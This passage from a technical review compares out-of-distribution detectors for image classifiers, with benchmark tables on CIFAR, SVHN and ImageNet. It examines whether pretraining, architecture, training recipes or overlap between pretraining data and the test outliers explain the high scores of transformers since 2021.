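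A second group, Koner and colleagues, reported similar transformer results in the same year. Their detector, OODformer, scored 99.5% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 98.3% on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. They describe their results as a new state of the art on all datasets, but their own comparison includes a higher score for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. SSD+, another contrastive method from 2021 that trains only on the ID images, scored 99.9%.

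The table below lists the main detectors in order. The near-OOD scores for MSP and for Lee and colleagues' detector come from Sastry and Oore. The SSD+ scores and the contrastive detector's score for CIFAR-100 against SVHN come from Koner and colleagues.

| Year | Detector | Data used besides the ID set | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 (near) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
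| 2016 | MSP | None | 89.9% | 79.5% | 77.1% |
| 2018 | Mahalanobis, several layers | Sample of the test outliers | 99.1% | 98.4% | 77.5% |
| 2018 | Same, tuned on adversarial images | None | 95.5% | 84.4% | – |
| 2020 | Gram matrices | None | 99.5% | 96.0% | 67.9% |
| 2020 | Contrastive training | None | 99.5% | 95.6% | 78.3% |
| 2021 | SSD+ | None | 99.9% | 98.2% | 78.3% |
| 2021 | Fine-tuned ViT, Mahalanobis | ImageNet-21k | 99.6% | 97.8% | 96.2% |
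| 2021 | OODformer | ImageNet-21k | 99.5% | 98.3% | 96.1% |

Differences of about a point between rows mean little, because the rows use different networks as well as different detection methods. Koner and colleagues list 95.9% for MSP on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, six points more than Lee and colleagues measured. For Lee and colleagues' detector on the near-OOD pair, Koner and colleagues list 55.3% and Sastry and Oore list 77.5%.

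Even so, far-OOD errors changed little in 2021. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the share of wrongly ranked pairs was about 0.5% in 2020 and about 0.4% for Fort and colleagues' transformer. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the transformers were in the same range as the best convolutional detectors. The large drop in errors was in the table's last column, where every detector without pretraining had scored below 80% except the hybrid model, which had reached 85%.

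Places365 is the exception among the far sets. Fort and colleagues compare their 93.9% for CIFAR-100 against Places365 with 82% for Winkens and colleagues, a reduction of about two thirds in wrongly ranked pairs. For CIFAR-10 the score rose from 95% to 98.5%. These gains are harder to attribute to a weak test, since a good convolutional detector had left plenty of room for improvement. But some Places365 classes are near-OOD, so this may be the same gain seen on near-OOD tests.

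OODformer's other results only partly fit this pattern. For a classifier of 30 ImageNet classes, it raised the AUROC from 94.6% to 99.7% when the outliers were photographs of birds, and from 98.3% to 99.9% when they were dogs. When one CIFAR-10 class was ID and the other nine were outliers, OODformer averaged 95.7%, only slightly more than the 94.3% of CSI, an earlier contrastive method. These tests are difficult because the outliers are other animals and vehicles, so pretrained transformers did not bring a large gain on every difficult task.

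### Scores after 2021

*MOODv2* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports what is probably the highest score for CIFAR-10 since then, 99.98%. This is an average over four outlier sets: Textures, iNaturalist and two collections of varied photographs, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O. Li, Chen and colleagues pretrained a ViT to predict the content of hidden patches in each image. The aim is to avoid shortcut learning, because a network needs a fuller picture of what images look like to fill in missing patches.

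The 99.98% can't be compared directly with the 2021 scores because the outliers are mostly different and the network was fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, not on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 training images only to work out what normal embeddings look like. Their score, ViM, combines the logits with the part of the embedding that lies outside the main directions in which ID embeddings vary.

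An ordinary ViT pretrained by classification already reached 99.63% with ViM, so the new pretraining accounted for only 0.35 points. The choice of score mattered much more. With MSP, the same ViT reached 52%, barely better than chance, probably because its final layer covered only ImageNet classes and CIFAR-10 images didn't look more like those than the outliers did. A detector might also do well on this test simply by using blur as a cue. The network takes images 224 pixels wide, so the tiny CIFAR-10 images are enlarged and blurry, while the outliers come from much larger photographs.

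With ImageNet-1k as the ID set, this difference in resolution disappears, and the average falls to 95.68%. The new pretraining helps much more here, where the ordinary ViT scored 81.4% at best. Scores on individual outlier sets range from 99.6% on iNaturalist to 91.5% on ImageNet-O, whose images were selected because they are hard for detectors.

Top scores on the original CIFAR pairs show little sign of improvement, and those for CIFAR-10, at least, can't rise much further. In April 2026 Wizwand, a website that ranks published results, listed 99.7% as the top AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 97.84% for CIFAR-100 against SVHN and 98.51% for CIFAR-10 against Places365. The last figure is the same as Fort and colleagues' 2021 result. The list omits higher scores from OODformer and SSD+ for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, so it may be missing other better results too.

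### What the scores mean in use

Suppose a detector checks 100,000 images, of which 100 are outliers, and its threshold catches 95 of them. The number of false alarms is then the FPR95 multiplied by the 99,900 ID images. Using Fort and colleagues' error rates:

| ID set and outliers | AUROC | FPR95 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Textures | 99.97% | 0.05% | about 50 | 66% |
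| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 99.58% | 1.90% | about 1,900 | 5% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 97.80% | 8.42% | about 8,400 | 1% |
| CIFAR-100, Places365 | 93.95% | 29.22% | about 29,200 | 0.3% |

The first two AUROCs differ by less than half a point, but the second detector raises almost 40 times as many false alarms. If someone spends five seconds on each alarm, checking them all takes about 12 minutes for the first detector, nearly three hours for the second and almost 12 hours for the third. Looking at all 100,000 images would take about 139 hours, so even the third detector saves most of the work, though it would be a poor choice for a system that has to stop a machine at every alarm.

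The figure of 50 false alarms is also uncertain. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so an error rate of 0.05% means the detector flagged five of them. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.12%, or roughly 15 to 120 false alarms.

The figure of 50 false alarms applies only if every outlier is a texture. The threshold that catches 95% of the textures flags five CIFAR-10 images, while the one that catches 95% of the house numbers flags 190. The texture threshold would therefore miss more than 5% of the house numbers. An operator who expects several kinds of outliers has to set the threshold for the hardest kind and accept the false alarms that come with it.

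The usual threshold lets 95% of ID images pass, so any detector that uses it raises about 5,000 false alarms in this example. Li and colleagues used such a threshold when they measured an FPR95 of 0.07% for MOODv2 on CIFAR-10. The detector misses almost no outliers at that threshold, but it still flags one ID image in 20. The operator could therefore let far more than 95% of ID images pass, though neither the AUROC nor the FPR95 shows how many outliers would then get through.

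## Does the gain come from the pretraining, the architecture or the training recipe?

Fort and colleagues' detector differed from its predecessors in several ways, so its scores alone can't show which change produced the gain. Comparisons that separate these changes suggest that the gain comes mainly from pretraining. It doesn't require attention, and a poor training recipe can lose much of the benefit of pretraining. Nearly all this evidence comes from near-OOD tests, where detectors' scores can differ more.

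### Networks with and without attention

Fort and colleagues fine-tuned five networks that had all been pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Two were convolutional networks from the BiT (Big Transfer) family. The larger one, BiT R101x3, has 101 layers, each three times the usual width. Another was MLP-Mixer, which cuts an image into patches as a ViT does but combines them using learned weights that stay the same for every image, instead of attention. The scores below are AUROCs on near-OOD tests.

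| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | 87.01% | 81.71% | 81.15% | 95.52% |
| BiT R101x3 | 91.55% | 90.10% | 83.69% | 94.55% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 90.40% | 95.31% | 90.22% | 97.85% |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.95% | 95.53% | 91.89% | 98.42% |
| ViT-B/16 with convolutional first stage | 91.71% | 96.23% | 92.08% | 98.52% |

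The larger BiT is slightly more accurate than the plain ViT, but it wrongly ranks about 10% of pairs made up of one CIFAR-100 image and one CIFAR-10 image, compared with 4.5% for the ViT. Accuracy therefore doesn't explain the gap. Neither does attention, because MLP-Mixer has none and still comes within a quarter of a point of the ViT. Both MLP-Mixer and the ViT work on patches and combine information from the whole image in every layer. The ViT with a convolutional first stage did best, so convolution isn't harmful in itself.

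The networks' developers also used their own pretraining recipes, which may account for some of the difference. Fort and colleagues took the published networks as they were and reported far-OOD scores only for the last one in the table, so their experiments can't show whether a pretrained BiT would have done just as well on house numbers.

They concluded that pretraining helps ViT and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT. Testing this would require measuring how much pretraining improves each network, but the comparison includes no versions without it.

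### With and without ImageNet-21k

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) did test such versions, comparing 26 ImageNet-1k classifiers, each with up to 11 detection scores. The outliers were NINCO, 5,879 images in 64 classes, checked by hand to exclude ImageNet-1k objects. This is mostly a near-OOD test, in which a detector must tell fur seals from sea lions and donuts from bagels. The table gives the share of outliers accepted as ID (FPR95 with ID images as the positives), averaged over the 64 classes.

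| Network | Mahalanobis, without ImageNet-21k | Mahalanobis, with | Best score, without | Best score, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 60.0% | 27.5% | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| BiT (convolutional) | 83.5% | 50.0% | 64.1% | 40.7% |
| SwinV2-B (transformer) | 63.9% | 62.8% | 60.0% | 37.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 65.8% | 49.6% | 58.6% | 40.5% |
| DeiT3-B (ViT, different recipe) | 64.0% | 53.9% | 56.9% | 47.7% |
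| EfficientNetV2-M (convolutional) | 62.5% | 62.9% | 54.4% | 45.4% |

When each network used its best detection score, pretraining on ImageNet-21k reduced the error in every pair, by between 9 and 30 points. Without that pretraining, the architecture made little difference on this test. The 12 networks trained only on ImageNet-1k all had errors between 54% and 64%, and the two lowest belonged to convolutional networks.

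BiT also gained about as much as ViT, 33.5 points against 32.5, when both used Mahalanobis distance. This counts against Fort and colleagues' conclusion, although the BiT here is narrower and the in-distribution classes are different.

SwinV2 is an odd case because pretraining barely changed its Mahalanobis error but cut its best error by more than 20 points. Pretraining evidently improved the network in a way that the plain Mahalanobis distance didn't capture. The likely reason is uneven embedding lengths, which Müller and Hein later found make the distance less reliable. They fixed this problem by normalising the embeddings of several networks, including SwinV2.

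Pretraining also makes classifiers more accurate, which largely explains the gain in detection with MSP. Across the 26 networks, MSP's error fell roughly in line with rising accuracy, though pretrained networks still did better than others of similar accuracy. For scores that use the embeddings, accuracy is a poor predictor of detection error. The pretrained BiT is less accurate, at 82.3%, than eight of the 12 networks without pretraining, but its lowest detection error, 40.7%, is well below all of theirs.

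Some of the most accurate networks were poor detectors. An EfficientNet trained using JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, reached 86.8% accuracy, but its best detection error was 55.7%. The same architecture trained without JFT-300M was less accurate, at 84.9%, but detected slightly better, with a best error of 53.7%.

Two ViTs pretrained with CLIP and fine-tuned directly on ImageNet-1k had best errors of 49.1% and 53.7%. With an intermediate stage of training on ImageNet-12k, a labelled subset of ImageNet-21k, the errors fell to 40.1% and 39.1%. The labelled images seem to provide something useful that hundreds of millions of captioned images don't. This could be better features or familiarity with the outliers, and we can't tell which from these results.

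Comparing ViT-B with DeiT3-B isolates the training recipe most cleanly, because the two share an architecture and pretraining data. DeiT3-B is more accurate (86.7% against 86.0%), but with Mahalanobis distance it accepts 53.9% of the outliers, compared with 27.5% for ViT-B. Even with its best detection score, DeiT3-B is 20 points worse.

Pretraining doesn't guarantee success even on extreme outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran a small far-OOD test on simple synthetic images. With Mahalanobis distance as the detection score, ConvNeXt accepted every plain black, white and grey image as in-distribution, with or without ImageNet-21k pretraining. For images of other single colours, pretraining cut the share accepted from 100% to 2.8%. The pretrained ViT accepted none of these images.

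### Do the pretraining labels matter?

A network can also learn from images without labels. DINO, for instance, trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a DINO ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100 and tested it on CIFAR-10, again a near-OOD task. It reached 88.95% accuracy and an AUROC of 88.78%.

The ordinary ViT was more accurate, so its fine-tuning was stopped early to make the comparison fair. At 88.71% accuracy, its AUROC was 93.05%. The paper attributes the difference of about four points to the labels. Further fine-tuning added another 2.5 points.

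Fort and colleagues describe the DINO network as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but Li and colleagues, who used a DINO ViT-B/16, list it as trained on ImageNet-1k. If both papers used the same public model, the labelled ViT was also trained on about 20 times as many classes, so the four-point difference can't be attributed to labels alone.

Either way, labels aren't essential. The DINO network still beat the 85% that was the best result before 2021.

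### Recipes that help accuracy and hurt detection

*Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) looks more closely at how a training recipe can damage detection. It compares older and newer versions of networks from torchvision, a widely used library of trained networks. The newer recipe raised the ImageNet-1k accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, from 76.2% to 80.9%. But the AUROC fell from 83.0% to 72.8% when the largest logit was the detection score, and from 84.0% to 53.5%, which is close to guessing, with another score based on logits. These figures average near-OOD and far-OOD sets, so they don't show how much of the loss was on far outliers.

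To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch on 200 ImageNet classes, adding one part of the new recipe at a time. Training for longer, hiding parts of the images, and changing their colours and brightness made little difference. Two techniques that alter the labels, label smoothing and mixup, caused the damage. Label smoothing typically sets the target for the correct class to about 90%. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, so the network might have to predict 70% dog and 30% truck for an image mixed in those proportions.

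Both techniques weaken the push that training gives to the largest logit. This would do no harm if it lowered every image's logit equally, but Xiong and colleagues measured a larger proportional drop for ID images than for outliers. Suppose an ID image's largest logit $s_i$ shrinks by a fraction $r_i$, and an outlier's largest logit $s_o$ shrinks by $r_o$. The ID image then scores at least as high as the outlier only if

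$$s_i \ \ge\ \frac{1-r_o}{1-r_i}\, s_o$$

When $r_i$ is larger than $r_o$, the fraction is greater than 1, and an ID image whose logit was only slightly higher than the OOD image's ends up with the lower one. For example, if an ID logit of 10 falls by 40% and an OOD logit of 9 falls by 30%, the new values are 6.0 and 6.3, and the detector ranks the pair wrongly.

Scores that use embeddings were much less affected. The nearest-neighbour score on ResNet-50 fell from 80.6% to 79.9%. This may also explain why label smoothing helped Winkens and colleagues' detector, which scored images by their embeddings. A training recipe can therefore harm one score while leaving another unharmed or even improving it.

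Since most of the damage is in the logits, Xiong and colleagues' simplest fix, AugDelete, retrains only the last layer, without label smoothing or mixup. It brought the AUROC of the largest logit back up to 83.1%, with an accuracy of 80.3%, and even retraining on a tenth of the training images gave a clear improvement. But FPR95 was still 63%, compared with 53% for the old network. A score that combines logits with nearest neighbours recovered only from 65.8% to 77.5%, far below its original 86.7%, so the embeddings must have been damaged too.

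Their other method, AugRevise, changes the training itself. It drops label smoothing, keeps mixup, and adds a penalty that pushes the largest logit of a blended image below that of a real one, so the blended images act as artificial outliers. On ImageNet-1k this gave an AUROC of 84.8% and an accuracy of 77.7%. Both are better than the old recipe's, but the accuracy is three points below the new recipe's.

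Accuracy is of little use for choosing between good classifiers as outlier detectors, although researchers have often assumed that more accurate classifiers detect better. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in how they were trained, averaging over 21 detection methods and four categories of outliers. Detection improves with accuracy at first. The least accurate networks are mostly ones trained to resist adversarial images, and this training lowers accuracy and brings the logits closer together. Above the accuracy of the standard network, the relationship turns slightly negative, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is too weak to predict how well a single network detects outliers.

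### Is fine-tuning still necessary?

Ren and colleagues' experiment with the plain Mahalanobis score showed that fine-tuning was essential to the 2021 results on near-OOD tests. Fort and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a small classifier on the embeddings with one labelled example from each outlier class. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the classifier reached 98.7% with a fine-tuned network and 88.7% with one whose pretrained weights they kept frozen. With 100 examples per class, the gap shrank to two points.

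*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six frozen transformers of the same size, with ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution set. DINOv2, which was pretrained on 142 million images without labels or captions, was clearly the best. With a nearest-neighbour score, it accepted an average of 29.3% of outliers across four sets, while SigCLIP, a relative of CLIP, accepted 54.2%.

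They then fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet-1k. Two of the four sets, iNaturalist and Textures, count as far-OOD in recent work, so this is one of the few direct comparisons of frozen and fine-tuned networks on far outliers. The table shows the share of outliers accepted.

| Outliers | Frozen DINOv2 | Fine-tuned DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (far) | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Textures (far) | 35.3% | 28.0% |
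| Places | 42.8% | 43.3% |
| SUN (scenes) | 36.0% | 36.4% |
| Average | 29.3% | 28.3% |

Simple fine-tuning made little overall difference to detection and had opposite effects on the two far sets, which is a fairer summary than Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that it makes detection worse. They base that conclusion on losses on three of the four sets, but two of those losses are half a point or less, and the gain on Textures is larger than all three losses together. The average AUROC did fall, from 92.7% to 92.2%.

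Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, also do without class labels. Their detector uses only the background term of Ren and colleagues' relative distance. This term is the distance to a single Gaussian for all ID embeddings, which here come from a frozen network. They test three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. For the CIFAR and SVHN tests, they shrank every image to 32 × 32 pixels before enlarging it, so that the detector couldn't identify outliers by their resolution. The scores are AUROCs.

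| DINOv3 size | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN (far) | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 (near) | 200 ImageNet classes vs two near-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 99.7% | 86.4% | 70.7% |
| Base | 99.0% | 92.3% | 79.7% |
| Large | 98.3% | 97.0% | 88.7% |

On the SVHN house numbers, the smallest frozen network does as well as Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned transformer, which scored 99.6%. Even the largest frozen network falls short of that transformer's 98.5% on the near-OOD pair. So fine-tuning, like labels, is unnecessary for a near-perfect score on SVHN, though it may still help with near outliers.

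Detection improves on average as the networks grow, as Barkley and colleagues conclude, but it gets worse on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. From the smallest network to the largest, the share of wrongly ranked pairs falls from 13.6% to 3.0% for CIFAR-100 outliers but rises from 0.3% to 1.7% for SVHN. If the SVHN score measured a general ability to recognise out-of-distribution images, it should have improved too.

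## Had the pretrained models already seen the test outliers?

Near-perfect scores mean less if the pretraining data included the same kinds of images as the test outliers. For example, a photograph of a honeycomb is an outlier for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but honeycomb is a class in ImageNet-21k. A detector pretrained on ImageNet-21k might flag that photograph and still miss a kind of image that wasn't in its pretraining data.

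### Same images, same classes or similar looks

Pretraining data can overlap with test outliers in three ways. It may contain the test images themselves (image overlap), other images of the same classes (class overlap), or images of different classes that look much like the outliers (visual overlap).

A network pretrained on all of ImageNet-21k has probably trained on the images in test sets drawn from it. Three test sets have this problem. ImageNet-O has 2,000 images from classes that are not in ImageNet-1k. ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes. The Semantic Shift Benchmark has an easy and a hard set of 1,000 classes each, chosen using distances in WordNet, the dictionary that supplies ImageNet's classes. However, none of the three is among the usual far-OOD sets.

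The far-OOD sets come from other collections, but some share classes with ImageNet. To find errors in tests of ImageNet-1k classifiers, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of several test sets for objects that belong to an ImageNet-1k class. ImageNet-21k includes the ImageNet-1k classes, so their counts also give a rough minimum for class overlap with the pretraining data of CIFAR classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

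In Textures, 25.6% of the images showed an ImageNet-1k class, such as honeycombs, bubbles or spider webs. So did 59.5% of the images from 50 Places categories, even though those categories were chosen to avoid ImageNet-1k classes. The full Places365 set may therefore overlap even more. Only 2.5% of the iNaturalist plant images showed an ImageNet-1k class.

SVHN probably overlaps much more loosely with the pretraining data. ImageNet-1k has classes for digital clocks and parking meters, so the pretraining images include digits, but as parts of larger objects whose labels don't depend on which digit is visible.

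Fort and colleagues' scores don't rise with overlap. Their CIFAR-100 detector did best on Textures (99.0%), worse on SVHN (97.8%) and worst on Places365 (94.0%), which seems to overlap the most. This is weak evidence, because some Places365 scenes are also close to CIFAR-100 classes.

Outlier sets that avoid ImageNet-21k entirely are hard to build. In 2022, Hendrycks and co-authors tried with Species, a collection of 700,000 wildlife photographs covering 1,316 species they chose as absent from ImageNet-21k. Bitterwolf and colleagues still found an ImageNet-1k class in 57% of the images they sampled from it, partly because the largest group is fungi and ImageNet-1k has a class for mushrooms. They took 35 classes from Species for NINCO, their hand-checked outlier set, and most of these fall under a broader ImageNet-21k class. For example, the California two-spot octopus has no specific class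 in ImageNet-21k but falls under "octopus".

### The charge of inflated scores

In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) object to ImageNet-OOD because pretrained models may already have seen similar images, "artificially inflating" their detection scores. They make the same objection to tests built from specialised collections of birds, aircraft and cars. These collections are so small that classifiers often need ImageNet pretraining, which makes the held-out classes familiar too. They present the inflation as a possibility and cite no measurement of it. They made their own dataset by photographing small objects, mostly foods, in an industrial sorting machine.

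Bitterwolf and colleagues report that Hendrycks and co-authors had already raised a similar objection to the CIFAR tests in 2022, remarking that CIFAR-100's classes overlap heavily with ImageNet-21k. This overlap might partly explain why pretrained networks are so good at telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images.

In *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) take almost the opposite view of the 2021 experiments. They describe the test outliers as completely different from the pretraining data because the images have such low resolution. The two views are compatible, since the first is about class overlap and the second is mostly about how the images look.

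Miyai and colleagues also don't regard familiar outliers as a flaw in a test. Pretraining images come largely from the web, and a website's users will send its classifier the same sorts of images. A high score on familiar outliers is therefore useful to whoever runs that website, but it is misleading as evidence about kinds of outliers absent from the pretraining data, such as a foreign object on a food conveyor.

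### Familiar outliers can be harder to detect

To test the effect of familiarity, Miyai and colleagues froze the weights of networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k and trained only a new final layer on the ID classes (a linear probe). They used MSP as the detection score.

The familiar outliers were ImageNet-1k photographs of things with no class in the ID set. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, these included acorns, digital clocks and toasters. Miyai and colleagues used only validation and test photographs, so the outliers resembled the pretraining data and shared its classes, but none of the images had been used in pretraining. The unfamiliar outliers were images from the other CIFAR set and scenes from the LSUN and iSUN collections, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

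The table shows results for three versions of a small vision transformer, ViT-S. One learned from ImageNet's labels, and the other two learned from the images alone, one with DINO and the other with a related method, iBOT.

| ID set | Pretraining | Accuracy | AUROC, unfamiliar scenes (iSUN) | AUROC, familiar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | With labels | 92.52% | 92.43% | 98.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | iBOT | 93.75% | 90.03% | 80.68% |
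| CIFAR-10 | DINO | 92.29% | 86.60% | 80.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | With labels | 75.73% | 75.20% | 89.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | iBOT | 78.45% | 78.83% | 55.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | DINO | 76.49% | 78.24% | 56.62% |

All three networks were pretrained on the same collection, so exposure to the outlier classes doesn't by itself guarantee a high score. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the two networks that learned without labels were more accurate than the third and better at detecting the unfamiliar scenes. But they were only slightly better than chance on familiar objects. A convolutional network pretrained with MoCo v2, another method that needs no labels, scored 49.2% on the same task.

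Miyai and colleagues explain this by linear separability, meaning how easily a flat boundary in embedding space can separate one class from the rest. Pretraining with labels pulls images of toasters together. When someone later adds a final layer for the CIFAR classes, the toaster images are still together and mostly outside the regions that the layer assigns to those classes. Pretraining without labels doesn't gather the toaster images, so they scatter, and some land deep inside the region for a CIFAR class, where the classifier is confident. This explanation is plausible, but they support it with a schematic drawing and don't measure how scattered the outliers are.

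The network that learned from labels scores higher on the familiar outliers in the table's last column, but sharpness alone could explain this. The familiar photographs are sharp, while the CIFAR images and the shrunken scenes are blurry from being enlarged. When the ID set was Food-101, a collection of ordinary-sized photographs of dishes, the order reversed. A convolutional network pretrained with labels scored 97.9% on the blurry scenes and 93.6% on the familiar objects.

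A fairer comparison uses two other sets of sharp photographs, iNaturalist and the scene collection SUN, in versions meant to exclude ImageNet-1k classes. The AUROCs are for convolutional networks with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution (ID) set.

| Pretraining | Familiar objects | iNaturalist | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 95.77% | 87.31% | 89.85% |
| SwAV (without labels) | 81.05% | 87.45% | 88.69% |

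Sharpness can't explain this pattern. The two networks did about equally well on the classes they hadn't seen, but the familiar classes were easier for the network that had learned their labels and harder for the other. The sets also differ in content, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that class overlap can raise or lower a detection score depending on how the network was pretrained.

The results for CLIP are also evidence against a simple link between familiarity and high scores. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, so Miyai and colleagues treat nearly all natural photographs as familiar to it. A linear probe on CLIP classified CIFAR-100 more accurately than one on a similar transformer pretrained with ImageNet labels (82.4% against 80.3%). But on scenes from Places, which usually count as far-OOD for CIFAR classifiers, CLIP scored 61.4% and the other transformer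 scored 81.8%.

### Ignoring the class boundaries

As a remedy, Miyai and colleagues propose skipping the final layer and applying the nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues directly to the frozen embeddings. For the MoCo v2 network with CIFAR-100 as the ID set, this raised the AUROC on familiar objects from 49.2% to 100.0%.

Blur probably contributed to that perfect score, since sharp photographs should be easy to tell from enlarged CIFAR images. But the remedy also worked with Food-101, where the ID images are not blurry, and raised the same network's score from 68.7% to 99.8%. With Caltech-101, a set of varied objects, it raised the DINO network's score from 94.7% to 97.9% but left the score of the transformer trained on labels at 98.6%.

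The nearest-neighbour remedy does worse than MSP on some unfamiliar outliers. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where both sets are equally blurry, the convolutional network pretrained with labels scored 88.3% with MSP but 81.6% with nearest neighbours. ViM, which combines embeddings with logits, scored 89.9% on that pair and 100.0% on the familiar objects.

Fine-tuning the whole network also removes most of the problem. With all weights fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, DINO's score on familiar objects rose from 80.0% to 99.1%, close to the 99.4% of the transformer pretrained with labels. Miyai and colleagues think fine-tuning makes the network forget what it had learned about the outlier classes. They didn't measure the forgetting, but if they are right, the 2021 scores are harder to explain by familiarity, because Fort and colleagues also fine-tuned all their weights and their detector would have lost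 much of the knowledge that supposedly helped it.

### Does pretraining help more with the classes it contains?

If pretraining improves detection because the network has seen the outlier classes, pretraining on ImageNet-21k should help most with outliers from ImageNet-21k's own classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-1k as the ID set and the 64 outlier classes of NINCO. To sort the outlier classes, they ran an ImageNet-21k classifier on the images and checked its eight most common predictions for each class. They counted 55 classes as overlapping with ImageNet-21k. The other nine include chicken quesadillas, cupcakes, fireworks, high heels and the mbira, a thumb piano.

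They concluded that pretraining did not affect the two groups substantially differently. Their results include seven networks, each with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. The table shows by how many percentage points pretraining reduced the share of outliers that the detector accepted as ID. A negative number means that pretraining made detection worse.

| Network | MSP, classes in ImageNet-21k | MSP, other classes | Mahalanobis, classes in ImageNet-21k | Mahalanobis, other classes |
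|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 18.3 | 13.5 | 33.8 | 24.9 |
| BiT | 12.1 | 4.5 | 32.1 | 42.3 |
| SwinV2-B | 20.9 | 6.1 | −1.8 | 18.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 18.3 | 12.7 | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| DeiT3-B, 384-pixel images | 6.8 | −2.5 | 9.1 | 16.3 |
| DeiT3-B, 224-pixel images | 6.2 | 1.3 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 14.6 | 14.1 | −1.1 | 3.5 |
| Average | 13.9 | 7.1 | 13.5 | 21.2 |

With the MSP score, pretraining helped all seven networks more with the classes in ImageNet-21k than with the other classes, though the difference was tiny for EfficientNetV2. But with Mahalanobis distance, it helped six of the seven more with the other classes.

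The exception is the ViT, which matters because the 2021 scores came from a ViT with Mahalanobis distance. Its gain from pretraining was about nine points larger for classes in ImageNet-21k, so these results don't rule out some benefit from familiarity. But pretraining still cut its error by 25 points on classes that aren't in ImageNet-21k, and familiarity with the class can't explain that reduction.

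Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that the two groups differ in size and difficulty. A single class can greatly change an average over nine classes. The pretrained ViT accepted none of the rosybells, a flowering plant, and 80% of the high heels. Replacing the high heels with a class as easy as rosybells would lower the nine-class average by almost nine points, as much as the difference in question. Most of the overlapping classes are animals and plants, while the others are mainly foods and objects. Even without ImageNet-21k pretraining, some networks did much worse on one group than on the other. One EfficientNet accepted 70% of the outliers from the overlapping classes and 56% of the rest.

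The sorting of classes was also rough. It matched "cable" with "cable television", and the overlapping group includes several classes whose match was unclear or very broad. A class without a match may still have similar-looking images in the pretraining data, so the test covers class overlap but not visual overlap. NINCO is mostly near-OOD, so the result may not carry over to far-OOD data such as house numbers or textures.

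NINCO also has a clear case in which familiarity didn't help. An ImageNet-21k classifier labelled 92% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. ImageNet-1k has a class for sea lions but none for fur seals. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, the ViT detector with Mahalanobis distance accepted 98% of the fur seals as ID. A network can evidently learn the difference in pretraining, but fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k doesn't train it to keep the two apart. The same detector accepted 84% of the doughnuts, often confusing them with bagels, even though ImageNet-21k has a doughnut class. It accepted only 11% of the fireworks, which have no ImageNet-21k class.

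These failures are all near-OOD, where the outliers are similar enough to an ID class that the model can assign them to it. No CIFAR-10 class resembles a honeycomb, so fine-tuning might preserve more of what the model learned about such images in pretraining.

### More data, or more similar data?

Li and colleagues accept that larger models and larger pretraining collections improve detection. They think more varied data gives the network more features that can separate outliers from ID images. They base their claim that scale doesn't remove the basic problem partly on a comparison of 54 models with nine architectures and six pretraining setups. This comparison can't separate the effect of familiarity with the test outliers from the effect of more varied data, because a larger collection is both more varied and more likely to contain those outliers.

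One of their smaller experiments is more informative about similarity. They trained a convolutional network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third, outlier class made up of cups and skyscrapers, then tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. It was good at flagging bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

In another test, Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about a varied collection of outlier photographs. This improved detection for most outlier sets but not for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They attribute this exception to how different the digits are from natural images.

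In both experiments, training on outliers helped mainly with similar outliers. If pretraining works the same way, its images of honeycombs and spider webs would help with Textures, while its images of clocks and parking meters would help little with SVHN. But the comparison is only approximate, because the networks in these experiments were explicitly trained to treat the extra images as outliers, whereas pretraining treats honeycombs as one more class to recognise.

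### An audit that tests for a different leak

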